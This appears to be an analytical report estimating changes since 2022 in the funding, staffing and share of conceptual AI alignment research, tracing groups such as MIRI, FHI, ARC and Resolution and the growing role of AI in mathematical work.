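| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Tests of a more predictable training method | No |
| Yonatan Kahn | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn | No |
| Bei Jiang | Existing rare-event statistics applied to language models' failures | No |
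| Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute | A study of whether models notice that they are being tested | No |

Three of the ten projects are mainly theoretical, or five if the unclear cases count. The same proportions of all 60 projects would be 18 to 30. This estimate is weak because UK AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and the other seven are known only because their institutions announced them. Even if the ten were a random sample, finding three theoretical projects would be compatible with a theoretical share of anywhere from under a tenth to nearly two-thirds of the whole programme. Applying the rule to UK AISI's full list of awards would give a much better estimate.

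The average award is £450,000, so 18 to 30 projects of average size would cost about £8 million to £14 million. The amount for theory is probably lower. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the four Canadian projects, two of which may be theoretical, each received only $165,000 for the first year. The total may also include cloud computing, which theorists need little of. Amazon offered up to £5 million of it at the UK government's launch.

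Most of this theory falls outside the narrower definitions. Of the three clear cases, only Van Roy's model of misalignment fits the middle definition, as behaviour alignment theory. The other two are closer to the study of many interacting AIs, which counts only under the broad definition. Several recipients already had university posts in economics, statistics or physics, so the money may bring established theorists into alignment part-time more often than it creates full-time jobs. However, the ELLIS award, which funds an empirical project, pays for five researchers to work full time for two years.

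The programme may have only one funding round. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round in summer 2026, but according to a later notice in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. UK AISI still expects to run other academic grant schemes. Most of the announced awards with a stated length last one or two years, so many projects could run out of money in 2027 or 2028.

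### Resolution's grant

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Pfau, who worked on asymptotic guarantees at UK AISI, describes the grant's purpose as faster progress towards "higher-confidence alignment", or evidence of the obstacles to it. This description doesn't specify the balance between theory and experiments. If Resolution spent a tenth of its guaranteed $108 million on theory, that $10.8 million would be more than five times the announced funding for all the middle agendas in 2023 and 2024.

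The grant also changes who pays for theory. In 2024 the main direct backers were a few smaller funds, one of which, the Long-Term Future Fund, had received part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Now the largest funder of AI safety is probably also the largest funder of theory, but most of its money for theory goes to one organisation. A theorist working alone on agent foundations gains nothing from the grant unless Resolution hires them or funds them from its small budget for outside research.

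### The figures by year

The best available figures measure different things, so the rows below can't be added together. Some Long-Term Future Fund grants also appear in the announced funding, which the table divides equally between 2023 and 2024. The last two rows record whole awards in the year they were announced, although the recipients will spend the money over a longer period. There is no usable figure for 2025.

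| $ million unless marked otherwise | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical grants except evaluations, theory and experiments together | 62.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 (projected) | | |
| Long-Term Future Fund's conceptual grants to individuals | 0.58 | 0.47 | | | |
| Announced funding, narrow definition | | 0.09 | 0.09 | | |
| Announced funding, middle definition | | 1.0 | 1.0 | | |
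| Announced funding, broad definition | | Over 6.6 | Over 6.6 | | |
| Alignment Project, mainly theoretical projects (rough estimate) | | | | | £8–14 million |
| Resolution, theory and experiments together | | | | | 160 |

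## Which conceptual research groups have closed, shrunk, opened or grown?

The agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), two of the best-known conceptual research groups, both closed in 2024. Resolution has since hired three of MIRI's theorists, and other groups have opened or grown. Across the groups with usable figures, there are now between 2 fewer and 11 more researchers than in 2022 under the narrow definition, and between 5 and 24 more under the middle one.

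### How big the groups were in 2022

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) lists 24 groups and projects and gives a rough size for most of them. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on the overview and expected it to contain mistakes. They knew little about alignment work at universities and included only a few academics. Some of the sizes are numbers of researchers, some are full-time equivalents (FTE), and some include everyone in a professor's laboratory.

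MIRI had 11 research staff, the most of any mainly conceptual group with a usable figure, but not all of them did conceptual work. One project was a dataset of stories whose characters think out loud, for training language models to do the same. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked on agent foundations, and Vanessa Kosoy worked on the learning-theoretic agenda. MIRI's *Our Team* describes five full-time researchers who worked on mathematics or decision theory: Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. MIRI called the list "non-exhaustive", so it probably had between 5 and 11 theorists in 2022, plus Kosoy, whom it listed as an associate.

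The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had three researchers. One of its two projects was an empirical test of whether language models could seek power, so perhaps only two of the three did theory. The equivalent of about two full-time people worked on John Wentworth's "selection theorems", which concern the kinds of agents that a process such as training tends to produce.

The overview is less useful for larger organisations. It lists about 20 FTE, with a question mark, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and 20 to 25 for DeepMind's two alignment teams. Both organisations had theorists and experimenters, but Thomas and Eli didn't estimate how many of each.

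### The losses at MIRI

MIRI's research had been shrinking for years before the agent foundations team left. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 dates the first cuts to late 2020 and 2021, so a count that starts in 2020 would show a bigger loss than one that starts in 2022. But many of the people affected by those early cuts may not have been theorists. According to a strategy update MIRI (2024) published in January, agent foundations was its focus from 2013, but from 2017 its main focus was a set of "engineering-heavy" projects, which it gave up as its main effort in December 2020.

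In the same update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, but that it would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. Five months later, in its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and its members would become independent researchers. The newsletter mentions "Scott Garrabrant and others" but doesn't give a number.

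Stephen McAleese's table of organisations records this as a loss of 10 FTE, which is probably too many. MIRI's *Team* still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under "Research" in May 2026. It also listed Max Harms and Brian Abeyta as researchers, without giving their topics. Most of the other 17 staff worked on governance, communications or operations.

MIRI's budget does not reflect how much its alignment research shrank. From 2019 to 2023, its yearly spending ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020). It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, the year the team left, and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, with the extra money for communications and governance staff. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in a forum comment that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

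### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was much bigger than MIRI's research team, but few of its staff worked on alignment theory. They also studied pandemics, ethics, the distant future and AI policy. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) puts FHI's peak at around 40 staff, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring in 2020, and the governance team, by then FHI's largest, left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Thomas and Eli estimated that about 20 people remained in 2022. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

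So half the staff had left two years before the official closure. Of the 20 who remained in 2022, about three belonged to a group that used causal models to study agents' incentives. They shared that project with DeepMind, so FHI's closure didn't necessarily end it. The totals for all three definitions of conceptual research also exclude the project. The closure may have deprived the field of a good place to think, but it probably removed very few people who fit the narrow or middle definition.

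### Where the researchers went

Demski's case shows how a closure can reduce research without reducing the number of researchers. In August 2024 he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on when one intelligent system can trust another, and asked readers for monthly donations. He had lost much of his research time to discussions about the team's future in the first half of the year, and then to job and grant applications.

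Staff pages give a misleading history of Demski's career. MIRI's old page still listed him and Garrabrant as full-time researchers in December 2024, five months after they had left. In spring 2026 MATS listed him as an independent researcher. Later that year he joined a new team at Resolution, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. A count of organisations' staff would have added and removed Demski as he moved, although he worked on the same subject throughout.

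The table tracks ten people who worked at MIRI or FHI, including Nate Soares, the main author of MIRI's agent foundations agenda, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Soares and Yudkowsky set up the agent foundations team and later lost hope that its work would produce useful results in time.

| Researcher | Earlier group | Latest known work | Still conceptual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | Agent foundations at Resolution, 2026 | Yes |
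| Abram Demski | MIRI | Agent foundations at Resolution, 2026 | Yes |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRI | Agent foundations at Resolution, 2026 | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI (associate) | Learning-theoretic agenda, 2025 | Yes |
| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | "Research" at MIRI, May 2026 | Probably |
| Michael Cohen | FHI | Reinforcement learning safety and theory of how future AI will behave, 2025 | Partly |
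| Stuart Armstrong | FHI and MIRI (associate) | Aligned AI, which he co-founded | Unclear |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Leading MIRI, now focused on policy and communications | Mostly not |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Leading MIRI, now focused on policy and communications | Mostly not |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI | Not on MIRI's or Resolution's lists in 2026 | Unknown |

Four of the ten clearly still do conceptual research, and two more probably or partly do. Two moved to policy and communications within MIRI, so their departure from research wouldn't change its total staff numbers. Armstrong may have moved to empirical work, since Aligned AI was developing algorithms and image datasets in 2022. He is listed under both FHI and MIRI, so adding the two institutes' losses would count him twice.

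These are ten of the more visible people, and less visible ones may have been more likely to leave. MIRI's old page names only five of its theorists, so as many as six of the 11 research staff from 2022 are unaccounted for. The six may include Soares, Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive AI the overview also lists under MIRI. There is even less information about the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its closing statement says that its alumni will continue their research in Oxford and elsewhere, but not who will do what. Sandberg particularly regrets the departure after 2020 of junior researchers, many of whom never worked on alignment.

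### Groups that opened or grew

ARC has grown a little. In January 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and four research collaborators, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but didn't say how many hours the collaborators work. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, is on neither list. By June 2024 he had become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so ARC hired more than enough people to replace him. Resolution wrote in June 2026 that ARC was "scaling up", so the present number may be higher.

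Alex Altair's agent foundations group, Dovetail, is the best example of new people entering the field. Dovetail's page describes Altair as a former MIRI fellow, but the other four contributors have less experience. Alfred Harwood, for instance, has a PhD in physics and became interested in agent foundations after joining a training programme in January 2024. Some of the five work only part-time, but most seem to be additions to the field.

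Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that doesn't appear in the 2022 overview, also set out to do agent foundations research and hoped to hire more people if it could afford to. The Israeli nonprofit ALTER (2024) reported that research on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with imprecise probabilities that is central to Kosoy's agenda, was continuing but separating from ALTER. Someone reading only ALTER's later reports could wrongly conclude that the research had ended.

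The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened after the 2022 overview and soon became important for alignment theory. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute's alignment work grew out of a safety case team he helped start shortly after he arrived, and that this team later split into several. The alignment team's size doesn't seem to be public.

Google DeepMind's conceptual alignment researchers are even harder to count. *PSA* lists the company's agent foundations work among the few direct efforts to align superintelligence but doesn't give the number of people doing it, and nobody outside the company could easily check.

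### Is Resolution a gain?

Few of the people at Resolution's launch were new to alignment. Of the seven founders named in its announcement, Geoffrey Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both places joined them. Adding Resolution's staff to older headcounts for UK AISI and Timaeus would count these people twice.

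Not all the founders are researchers. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* describes his previous job as running strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. Two weeks after the launch, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation, then called Sequent, was changing its name because a formal verification startup already used that name. A count compiled from news about "Sequent" could easily mix up the two.

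A transfer can still increase the amount of conceptual research. In 2022 Irving worked on debate at DeepMind. He then went to UK AISI, where alignment eventually fell to about 20% of his technical advising, with the rest going to AISI's other research teams. If he now spends all his time on alignment, the field has gained most of an FTE without gaining a person. UK AISI has lost some of its researchers, but in August 2026 it was still offering the alignment team's help to people with grants, so the team hadn't closed.

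Resolution's agent foundations team also consists largely of people who were already in the field. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and it aims to continue research "in the spirit of" MIRI's old team. At least one of the five went without a salary for a while after leaving MIRI, so stable jobs could let the members do more research than before. Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

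Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 FTE by mid-2028. That would be a large increase for a field this small, but the figure includes experimenters and engineers. How much the field grows would also depend on where the new staff come from. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be competing with other new organisations for the same people. It offers much higher pay than nonprofits and universities usually do, which could draw people away from smaller theory groups but could also attract mathematicians new to alignment, who would add to the number of people in the field.

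### A ledger of the groups

The table gives an early and a recent figure for each group, with dates and sources. Some figures are headcounts and others are full-time equivalents (FTE). A dash means the group didn't exist yet or wasn't in the 2022 overview.

| Group | In 2022, according to Thomas and Eli | Most recent figure | Source of the recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, research staff outside governance | 11 | 4 (May 2026), before Eisenstat moved to Resolution | MIRI |
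| FHI, all staff | About 20 | 0 (April 2024) | Sandberg |
| ARC, full-time researchers | 3 | 5 (January 2026) | ARC |
| Wentworth's research | About 2 FTE | At least 2 people (2025) | Arb Research |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 1 person named | 3 FTE (2025) | Arb Research |
| Brain-like AGI safety | About 4 people | 1–5 FTE (2025) | Arb Research |
| CHAI | About 20 FTE, with a question mark | No comparable figure | |
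| DeepMind, alignment teams | 20–25 FTE | No figure for theorists (June 2026) | *PSA* |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5–10 FTE | No total, but still has conceptual researchers (August 2026) | CLR |
| Dovetail | – | 5 people (May 2025) | Dovetail |
| Orthogonal | – | 1 FTE (2025) | McAleese |
| UK AISI, alignment team | – | Active, but no figure (August 2026) | UK AISI |
| Resolution, agent foundations team | – | 5 people (2026) | Gillen |

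The apparent fall in the number of researchers working on brain-like AGI safety may come from comparing a headcount with full-time equivalents (FTE). In 2022 Steven Byrnes was the main researcher, and three other independent researchers were working on projects he had proposed. Counting those three as full-time gives four people, while Arb Research's range starts at 1 FTE. The other three may have stopped, or they may never have worked on it full time.

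### The net change

Only some of these groups can be used to estimate a net change, because the others have no recent figure or fall outside the narrow and middle definitions. For 2026, the table below counts Eisenstat under Resolution instead of MIRI, and allows for up to three other theorists at MIRI. It gives Dovetail a range of 2 to 5 FTE because some of its contributors are students. It counts Orthogonal as 0 or 1 because it is unclear whether the group is still active.

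| Group | Definition | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's theorists | Narrow | 5–11 | 0–3 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Narrow | 1 | 3 |
| Wentworth's research | Narrow | 2 | 2 |
| Dovetail | Narrow | – | 2–5 |
| Orthogonal | Narrow | – | 0–1 |
| Resolution's agent foundations team | Narrow | – | 5 |
| **Total, narrow definition** | | **8–14** | **12–19** |
| ARC | Middle | 2–3 | 5 |
| Asymptotic guarantees, at UK AISI and elsewhere | Middle | – | 5–10 |
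| **Total, middle definition** | | **10–17** | **22–34** |

Under the narrow definition, the change is between −2 and +11, with a gain of four or five at the midpoints. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many of MIRI's 11 research staff were theorists. If eight of them were, the change would be between +1 and +8. A small increase is therefore more likely than a decrease, but the evidence is weak.

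Both the 2022 and current totals also leave out people who don't belong to a listed group. The Long-Term Future Fund alone made conceptual grants to 11 people in 2022, and most of them don't appear in the overview. If many of them have since stopped, the narrow group may have shrunk even though the organisations grew. A recent conference suggests a fair number of people outside these groups are still interested. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day meeting on the mathematics of agency in March 2026, with about 35 people. That is about twice the narrow total, though some attendees were probably students or researchers from other fields. David Udell, one of the organisers, had received a conceptual grant from the fund in 2022.

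Under the middle definition, the number of researchers rose more clearly, by between 5 and 24, but this depends heavily on the row for asymptotic guarantees. Without that row, the increase would be between 0 and 14. Some of the people in the row already did conceptual work in 2022 under another heading. Irving's work on debate, for example, counted only under the broad definition. The row also relies on Arb Research's 2025 estimate and assumes that people who have since moved from UK AISI to Resolution still work on the same problems.

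Counting CHAI could reduce the increase further. Its best-known theoretical idea is an AI that is unsure what people want and tries to learn it from them. The agenda that includes this idea had an estimated 3 FTE in 2023 and no entry in the 2025 Shallow Review. If all three researchers had stopped, the lowest estimate of the change under the middle definition would fall from +5 to +2. Both totals also omit theorists who study how powerful AI will behave, or how to make it accept correction, because the 2022 overview gives no usable figures for them.

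## Has conceptual research shrunk in absolute terms or only as a share?

The number of conceptual researchers probably hasn't fallen since 2022. Their share of the field has probably fallen under the narrow definition, because the rest of the field grew faster, but it may have held steady under the middle definition.

### How the share can fall when nobody leaves

The share is the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) doing conceptual research divided by the FTE in the whole field. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people did conceptual research in both 2022 and 2025. McAleese counted about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 604 in 2025, so the share would have dropped from 16.7% to 8.3% even though the group had not shrunk. Even if the group had grown to 60, its share would have dropped to 9.9%. To keep its share, it would have had to double from 50 to about 101 people. With the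 field growing by about 26% a year, a group that stays the same size loses roughly a fifth of its share every year.

The size of the drop also depends on the denominator.

| Denominator | 2022 total | 2025 total | 50 people in 2022 | 50 people in 2025 | 60 people in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 300 | 604 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| All AI safety | 400 | About 1,100 | 12.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
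| AI research as a whole | 100,000 | 220,000–270,000 | 0.05% | About 0.02% | 0.02–0.03% |

The last row is very rough. It starts from Aschenbrenner's 2023 figure for machine learning researchers and adds three years of growth at 30% to 40%, the rate a commenter on McAleese's post suggested for AI capabilities research.

The share of technical safety researchers who do conceptual work is the right measure of whether technical researchers have turned from theory to experiments. Including policy staff in the total makes the drop steeper, but few of them would otherwise have done theoretical research. The share of all AI researchers is more useful for judging how neglected conceptual work is compared with building more capable systems. On that measure, AI safety as a whole roughly kept its share, at 0.4% to 0.5%, while the hypothetical group of 50 lost more than half of its share.

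Errors in the total also affect the share. If McAleese missed a third of the field in 2025, the true total was 906 and the 50 people made up 5.5% of it. If he missed a third in both years, both shares are too high, but the share still fell by half.

Dividing the figures in the ledger of groups by McAleese's totals gives a rough estimate of the actual shares. Some of the latest figures are from 2026, so the last column assumes that the field grew by another 26% after his 2025 count.

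| Definition | 2022 | Latest, out of 604 | Latest, out of 761 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2.7–4.7% | 2.0–3.1% | 1.6–2.5% |
| Middle | 3.3–5.7% | 3.6–5.6% | 2.9–4.5% |

The ledger leaves out most independent researchers, so these shares are probably too low. They are still more useful for comparing years than McAleese's own labels, because McAleese classifies theorists in mixed teams under other subjects.

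### Why the staffing ranges can't show a decline

The Shallow Review's estimates for the middle definition in 2025 add up to 14 to 73 FTE. If the estimates for a second year gave the same range, both ranges could be correct even if the true number had fallen from 73 to 14, a loss of about four-fifths, or risen from 14 to 73.

Such extremes are unlikely. The narrower estimate for 2025, which assumes independent errors, was about 43.5 ± 11 people. If two years each have that much uncertainty, the change between them is known only to within about 16 people, so a loss of ten researchers, nearly a quarter of the group, could easily go undetected.

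Errors that repeat every year matter less for measuring change. If the reviewers always count three people too many in a group, the change between the yearly totals is still correct. But the errors cancel out like this only if the reviewers keep the same agendas and estimate them in the same way, and they changed both the agendas and the method between 2023 and 2025.

### Following the same people

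Following named people from one year to the next is more precise. Suppose a list has 40 conceptual researchers in the first year. Two years later, 30 are still doing conceptual work, 6 have stopped, 4 are untraceable, and 8 newcomers have joined. The group now has 38 to 42 people, depending on how many of the untraceable four still do conceptual work, so the change is between −2 and +2. Someone still has to decide whose work counts as conceptual, but they can apply the same rule in both years.

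The Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda at 1 to 10 FTE in 2025, the same range as in 2024, so the change could be anything from −9 to +9 FTE. The same entry names four researchers: Mark Xu, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte and George Robinson. The staff figures in the ledger are more precise, and show that ARC gained two or three researchers between 2022 and January 2026, even though it paused hiring in January 2024.

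ARC's founder, Christiano, has since returned as its executive director, and writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it will probably grow rapidly over the next few months. He still works for the US government one day a week, so he adds at most 0.8 FTE. On a staff list, his departure for the government and his return would each count as one whole person.

A fair comparison needs both a past list of researchers, to show who left, and a current list, to show who joined. Of the ten people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute traced earlier, between two and six have stopped doing conceptual work, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. Four of Dovetail's five contributors appear to be newcomers. The net change is between −2 and +2 people, though some of the newcomers are students and some of the people who left had decades of experience.

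Checking names also shows that the ledger may count some existing researchers as new. It lists five current members of Resolution's agent foundations team. Three of them worked at MIRI in 2022, so they are counted in both years and don't affect the change. The other two, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, belonged to no listed group in 2022, so they are counted as new. If both were already doing conceptual work then, the change is between −4 and +9 under the narrow definition, instead of −2 and +11, and between +3 and +22 under the middle definition. An increase is still more likely than a decrease, but under the narrow definition the likely gain is only two or three people.

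On the other hand, the ledger misses some groups because they are so new. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) plans to produce definitions of safety, mechanisms with guarantees and proofs of what is impossible, much as cryptographers did for secure communication. One of its founders is Shafi Goldwasser, whose papers the Shallow Review had already listed under corrigibility. A month after RESI was announced, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). Founders who keep their university posts may each add only a fraction of an FTE, but the people they hire could add more.

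### One funder's cut or a fall in all funding?

One funder's database can be a misleading guide to total funding, just as one organization's staff page can be a misleading guide to the number of researchers. If one funder cuts its grants for theory from $2 million to $500,000 while another raises its own from $500,000 to $2.5 million, the first funder's records show a 75% fall, even though combined funding has risen 20%, from $2.5 million to $3 million.

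Open Philanthropy's cut between 2022 and 2024 was at least partly of this kind, since theorists got most of their direct funding elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund directly funded several of the middle agendas, so its decline and closure are better evidence that some theorists lost funding, especially those working alone.

Nobody has added up what all funders gave to theory in each year, so the total may have dipped in 2024 or 2025, but any dip would have ended by 2026. Publicly announced funding for the middle agendas was about 1% of AI safety grants in 2023 and 2024. The same share of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's figures add up to for 2026 would be $18.5 million. Resolution could supply all of that by spending 17% of its guaranteed $108 million on theory. The $1.85 billion and the $108 million both count multi-year commitments in a single year, and the $1.85 billion is mostly forecasts,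 but total funding for theory is still unlikely to be lower now than in 2024.

The picture is more mixed for individual recipients. Abram Demski's funding dipped when he left MIRI and recovered when he joined Resolution. Another theorist who lost a grant in 2024 and didn't join a large organisation may not have recovered the funding.

Theorists also depend more on one funder's decisions than they used to. Resolution says that Coefficient Giving is currently its only funder and that it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown results. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in safety funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. If Coefficient Giving made another cut like the one before 2024, the middle agendas could now lose much of their funding.

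### Decline, movement or a sensible change of method

There is good evidence that an older route into conceptual research has narrowed, particularly for newcomers to agent foundations. MIRI's agent foundations team and the Future of Humanity Institute closed, training programmes moved towards empirical mentors, and the fund that paid many independent theorists no longer exists. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. People who say that conceptual research is in decline can cite these changes as well as its falling share, but the changes are weaker evidence that fewer people do the work, since several of those who lost jobs carried on elsewhere.

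The moves from MIRI and the UK AI Security Institute to Resolution support the view that conceptual research has gone to new groups. It has also spread into universities in ways that staff pages rarely show. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* describes a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in autumn 2026 that covers debate, the off-switch game and Arrow's theorem, which limits how a group can combine its members' preferences. Teaching or taking the course would not put anyone in McAleese's table, although the course projects could turn into research.

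There is less evidence of movement into companies. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study agents, among Google DeepMind's safety teams. The evidence about other companies mostly counts against such movement. Resolution thinks that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. OpenAI said it funded the Alignment Project partly because "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" is needed outside the company in case its own methods stop working as models improve. A company with a large conceptual team would have less reason to pay others for this work. But company teams publish selectively, so outsiders could easily miss a few theorists.

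A smaller share might also be a reasonable response to progress. In 2016 there were no large language models to study, and theorists had to guess what powerful AI would look like. Researchers can now test honesty, deception and resistance to oversight directly. Even Paul Christiano, who has just chosen to lead a theory organisation, doesn't want most people to work on theory. He says in a footnote that he underrated scientific understanding of AI in 2016 and now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods.

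Christiano thinks conceptual research should get more resources than it does. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He also argues against waiting until existing methods fail to work on the problem, because people would have little attention for new ideas during a crisis and AI systems might still be bad at conceptual research. His argument implies a share well above zero, but he doesn't say how large, so we can't tell from the counts whether 2% or 4% is too little.

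A commenter on his post questioned whether direct study has achieved as much as this view assumes. The commenter thought that most practical alignment work consists of more reinforcement learning on examples of good behaviour, and that models from companies with quite different approaches had security incidents at roughly similar rates. If that's right, the fact that there are now systems to experiment on isn't enough to justify the shift to experiments. Staffing figures can't help settle this dispute, but it would help to have evidence that methods tested on today's models keep working on stronger ones.

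Many experiments also have a conceptual part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and then judge what the result implies about alignment. Someone who spends a month on that judgement is doing conceptual work within an empirical project, but every count so far would classify the month as empirical.

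### Does headcount still measure capacity?

Two groups with the same FTE can have very different capacities. If a graduate student replaces a theorist with ten years' experience, the count stays the same, but the student may take years to learn which problems are worth attempting. Theorists with separate research programmes also add less to each other's work than you would expect from their combined headcount, because a new person working on natural abstractions may do nothing to speed up work on debate.

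Researchers also need time for conceptual work, and a full-time post doesn't guarantee it, as Demski's last months at MIRI showed. ARC, by contrast, had only a handful of researchers in 2025 but reported its fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since 2022. A secure salary can give people time for questions that produce no paper for years. The newer groups don't necessarily offer that time, even if they free people from academic publishing. Tsimerman's institute will bypass peer review to publish as quickly as possible, and Resolution also intends to publish quickly. Both expect superintelligence to be close enough that slow work might arrive too late.

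The largest change is in what one theorist can do with AI. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. MIRI, which used to employ people to prove theorems about agents, published a briefing on the proof, *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026).

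By August, OpenAI had used another model to solve ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said each cost under $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. At $2,000 each, the $180,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund once paid for a year of John Wentworth's research would buy 90 attempts.

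Experience with AI in alignment theory has been less dramatic, though it has changed quickly. *LLMs for Alignment Research* (April 2024) reported that language models produced "garbage" when asked about technical safety work but were already helpful with programming. In *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway* (2025), a contributor thought that AI could help with the theory of tiling agents if it produced fewer fake proofs.

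In spring 2026, a colleague of David Lorell, who works on natural abstractions, described their experience in a reply to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). Lorell tried to give a language model some task at least once a day on average. The models were good at finding known facts, often wrote useful code, and occasionally completed technically dense but conceptually simple proofs. For anything novel they were "almost always useless". After newer models came out, the colleague said these were better at what earlier models could already do, but that it was too soon to judge them on new theory.

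Other theorists have gone further. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. In October, a participant in the MATS training programme published *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), about players whose present and future selves work against each other, and said the mathematics had relied on "substantial AI assistance". In spring 2026, David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that AI would take over well-defined mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning, and concluded that funders of theory should expect to need people for longer. The Erdős result came soon afterwards, so that gap may have been much shorter than he thought.

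How much AI can increase a theorist's output by proving theorems depends on how much of the theorist's time goes into proofs. If proofs took 40% of that time and AI did them all instantly, the theorist could produce about 1.7 times as much. If checking the AI's proofs took half as long as writing them by hand, that would fall to 1.25 times. *Even more on AI and math* is a first-hand account by a theorist whose open problem AI had solved. Working through the proof took so long that the theorist's other work fell behind, and the theorist expects many more such proofs.

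The rest of the job may be harder to hand over. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, whose results experts can check and agree on, from "fuzzy" ones without clear criteria. Proving a stated theorem is a crisp task, while choosing a research direction is a fuzzy one. Choosing a definition is often fuzzy too, and Resolution suggests it may be the hardest part of mathematics. A correct proof that relies on a bad definition of safety could leave researchers overconfident.

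For the same reason, counting each AI system as a researcher would exaggerate capacity. Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies of a model share training data and internal parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in 100 AI-written analyses had an average correlation of only 0.1, combining the analyses would protect against error about as well as combining nine independent ones.

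AI may also be adding more capacity to empirical work than to theory. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that worked as researchers and reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated tests. The paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and much of conceptual alignment is research of that kind. If AI does add more to empirical work, theory's share of the field's capacity could fall even while its share of the people stays the same.

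Heavy use of AI could also leave fewer experienced theorists. The mathematician Tao (2025) argues that people who search for a proof themselves learn from failed attempts and from comparing their ideas with earlier work. A student who gets the proof from an AI misses much of that training, and may later find it harder to tell whether the AI is proving the right thing.
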